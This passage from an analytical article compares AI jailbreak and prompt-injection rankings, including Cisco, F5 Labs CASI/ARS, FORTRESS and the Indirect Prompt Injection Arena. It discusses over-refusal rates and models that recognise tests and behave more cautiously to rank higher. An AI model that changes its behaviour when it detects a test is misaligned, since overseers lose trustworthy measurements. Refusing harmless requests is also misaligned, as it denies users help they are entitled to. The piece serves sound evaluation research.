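| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 (5.89%) | 4 (20.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 (6.49%) | 7 (44.8) |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

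ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 80, so ρ is 1 − 480/504, or about 0.05, which means the two orders are practically unrelated. The four models in the middle of the Challenge ranking are too close to separate, but treating them as tied raises the correlation to only about 0.3.

Six newer models appear in both Cisco's multi-turn test and the May 2026 lists from F5 Labs. CASI measures resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, while the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) measures resistance in multi-step agent scenarios. Higher scores on both mean greater resistance.

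| Model | Cisco multi-turn (ASR, share of attempts) | CASI | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 (12.2%) | 6 (87.1) | 3 (91.9) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2 (12.6%) | 5 (91.5) | 5 (87.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 (13.4%) | 2 (97.0) | 2 (94.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 (13.5%) | 1 (98.3) | 1 (94.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 (16.2%) | 3 (95.9) | 4 (90.5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 (24.7%) | 4 (95.4) | 6 (outside the top ten) |

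The correlation with Cisco's order is −0.49 for CASI and 0.31 for ARS. With six models, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.49 would occur by chance more than a third of the time, so neither figure is strong evidence by itself. F5 Labs' March lists share a different set of six models with Cisco's test, which give correlations of 0.09 for CASI and 0.94 for ARS. In both months, ARS agreed better than CASI with Cisco's multi-turn test, as one would expect if ARS and Cisco's test both measure resistance to sustained pressure.

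Agreement is also hard to detect when few models appear on both top-ten lists. Nearly all the models on both lists are fairly resistant, and Cisco's margins of error are too wide to separate the first five in the table. The rankings agree more about very weak models. Conley and Chang broke Gemini 3 Pro in 73% of multi-turn attacks, and it scored 64 on CASI in March, when the top ten required about 86. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and its June 2025 version was second to last among the models named in FORTRESS's main table.

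#### Reasons for disagreement

**Threat.** FORTRESS tests whether systems will help with weapons, political violence and crime, whereas in the Challenge attackers tried to make agents break their rules. This may be why GPT-4o is third of the eight in one and last in the other. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol shared first place in Timm and colleagues' test of dangerous requests in July 2026, but in Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark that month it was compromised ten times as often as Claude Opus 5. The two results are compatible, but a buyer who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

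**Attacker effort.** Contest entrants could keep trying for weeks, while FORTRESS gives an attacker one message per goal. Even within Cisco's study, the single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the models differently.

**Settings.** Claude Sonnet 4 ranks joint second in FORTRESS with extended reasoning on (risk score 18.1) and joint fourth with it off (24.4). F5 Labs couldn't tell whether Grok 4.20's high score in April 2026 came from a lasting change or a rewritten system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

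A model's rank can depend on the date of the ranking. In January 2026, CASI ranked three Claude 4.5 models in the order Opus, Sonnet, Haiku. By March the order had reversed, although no score had moved by more than 2.4 points. Newer models can change a developer's standing much more, as Gemini 4 did for Google.

### Refusing everything

Rankings can also agree because they share a flaw. An assistant that answers every message with "I can't help with that" never breaks, so it would come first on every list that counts only breaks, even though it would be useless to the library.

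A system may also resist attacks because it can't do what the attacker wants. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 came seventh on F5 Labs' ARS list in August 2026, ahead of several much more capable models, although it scored only 4.9% on F5 Labs' measure of general performance. F5 Labs doesn't explain this result, but a model that loses track of multi-step tasks will also fail to follow a multi-step attack. Publishing a capability score beside the resistance score, as F5 Labs does, at least lets readers notice such cases.

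FORTRESS measures false refusals as well as risk. Scale AI wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts and paired each one with a harmless request on a similar topic. One prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a historical crime, while its harmless partner asks for an account of what happened. The risk score is the average share of "yes" answers to four to seven yes-or-no questions about each reply to an attack. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. An assistant that refused everything would score 0 for risk and 100 for over-refusal.

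Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in the main table but refuses 21.1% of harmless requests, more than any other model there. To show how such refusals affect the ranking, the last two columns give each model's total penalty on a hypothetical service that receives 100 attacks and 900 harmless requests on sensitive topics. A risk score of 13 counts as 13 fully successful attacks in 100. Each false refusal adds one point to the penalty, and each successful attack adds 50 points in the first of these columns and 10 in the second.

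| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused | Total cost at 50 points per attack | Total cost at 10 points per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% | 838 | 319 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% | 867 | 227 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 18.1 | 5.2% | 950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning on | 24.8 | 1.9% | 1,255 | 265 |

At 50 points, the order is the same as in the plain risk ranking. At 10 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from first to last. It ranks above o3 only if one successful attack is worse than about 40 false refusals, which is plausible if the attack obtains help with a chemical weapon but not if it only reveals the ending of a story.

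There is also a simpler argument for o3. The two models' risk scores are so close that Scale AI ranks both first, but the gap in false refusals is far too large to be due to chance. Models also don't have to trade one kind of error for the other. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on has a lower risk score than Claude 3.5 Haiku and refuses far fewer harmless requests.

A model that answers all of the paired requests badly still gets a perfect over-refusal score, so organisers should also check that a sample of the answers would have helped the person asking.

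### Predicting failures in use

No published study appears to have compared systems' positions in a red-team ranking with how often attacks on them succeeded in actual use. The claim that a higher-ranked system will suffer fewer successful attacks is therefore a reasonable but untested assumption. Kaur compares this to medicine, where a substitute measure supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned.

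Counting reported incidents wouldn't reliably show whether higher-ranked systems resist real attacks better, because popular systems attract more attacks and developers who monitor misuse closely find more of it. Timm and colleagues cite reports of terrorists and state-backed hackers using AI models, but such reports don't give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

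Rankings of models may also miss failures in the products built on them. In November 2025, F5 Labs noted seven newly disclosed attacks on ChatGPT that exploited its connections to other services and worked without any action by the user. GPT-5's CASI score still rose from 79.0 to 80.3 that month, because CASI tests the model and not those connections.

A large operator could test the assumption by randomly assigning its users to one of two assistants for several months. Both assistants would face similar attackers, and the operator could check whether their numbers of confirmed breaks match their order in the ranking. The same reviewers would have to search both sets of logs equally hard. Serious breaks may be too rare to compare, but common ones, such as spoiled endings, would at least show whether the ranking predicts anything.

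### Pressures on the ranking

A test that passes these checks can lose its validity once companies care about the result.

#### Tuning to the test

Developers can train a model on any attacks they have seen. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave partner companies the attack data for their own models and for open-weight ones. The data helps these companies fix real weaknesses, but may also give them an advantage over non-partners in the next round.

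Developers also use evaluators' tools. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.8 includes results from the ART benchmark and from Shade, Gray Swan's attack program. This doesn't show that Anthropic tuned its models to Gray Swan's rankings, and its models also do well in rankings from F5 Labs and FAR.AI, which use different attacks.

Scale AI keeps some FORTRESS prompts private as a safeguard, but its leaderboard combines results on public and private prompts into one score, so readers can't see whether a model does suspiciously well on the public ones. The red team also developed the attacks against a range of leading models, and this may favour newer models.

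F5 Labs refreshes its attacks instead. In June 2026, the largest Qwen3.5 model lost about 15 points on CASI and the other two lost 11 and 18, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost fewer than five. New attacks could explain this pattern if the Qwen models had mainly learned to resist the old ones. Such cases would be easier to interpret if evaluators followed Kaur's recommendation to report success rates separately for familiar attacks and for families of attacks held back from developers. A large gap between the two rates would be strong evidence that a model had been tuned to the familiar attacks.

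#### Sponsors and judges who are also ranked

The Arena's sponsors included companies whose models it ranked, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios. A company could, even unintentionally, influence the choice of scenarios so that they avoided its own models' weaknesses. Hiding the models' names prevented entrants from favouring a sponsor, but it did not address this risk.

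UK AISI and CAISI provide some independent oversight. NIST says that CAISI contributed to the analysis methods and will receive data from the contest. Outsiders can run the published scenarios with their own attacks, but they can't fully check the original ranking because the organisers have released only 95 of the successful attacks, all of them against Qwen. A stronger safeguard would be to let people with no ties to the ranked companies choose the final scenarios.

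FORTRESS has a similar problem with its judges. The three models that grade the replies, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also ranked, and automated judges are known to favour their own answers. Taking the majority verdict limits the influence of any one judge. Scale AI could check for favouritism by recomputing each of these models' scores without its own vote.

#### Evaluators who sell defences

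F5 and Cisco both sell security products, so they have a reason to make every model look weak but no obvious reason to favour one model over another. The absolute rates they report and the advice they give therefore warrant more caution than the order in which they rank the models. The order also becomes suspect if a ranked developer is a major customer or partner, so evaluators should publish those relationships.

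Gautam and colleagues recommend that whoever maintains a test used for purchasing be independent of the companies whose models it compares. They also publish their code, settings and raw results so that critics can repeat a comparison with a stronger auditor. Publishing these is a better safeguard than a promise of independence, because others can find mistakes whatever the evaluator's motives.

#### Systems that recognise a test

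Some models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. If Alder recognises the testers' messages and becomes unusually cautious, while Birch treats them like any others, Alder will rank higher than its resistance to real attacks justifies.

Sending more test messages may not help because, as Kaur points out, a system might adopt a single strategy once it detects a test. If it then refuses everything, thousands of replies provide little more information than the first. Testing the attackers on a system known to be weak doesn't solve this either, because the system being ranked may be better at recognising the test.

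Petri's current version includes measures to make tests harder to recognise, but Gautam and colleagues switched them off for their comparison, and SimpleAudit has none. The librarians could hide the same attacks in conversations copied from real readers, with personal details removed, and compare the results with those from the plain messages. If Alder breaks much more often in the realistic conversations and Birch doesn't, Alder's place in the original ranking may have depended on recognising the test. The realistic version could also be a harder test for Alder, so the librarians should try harmless requests in both formats. If Alder also refuses more of the harmless requests in the plain format, test recognition becomes the more likely explanation.
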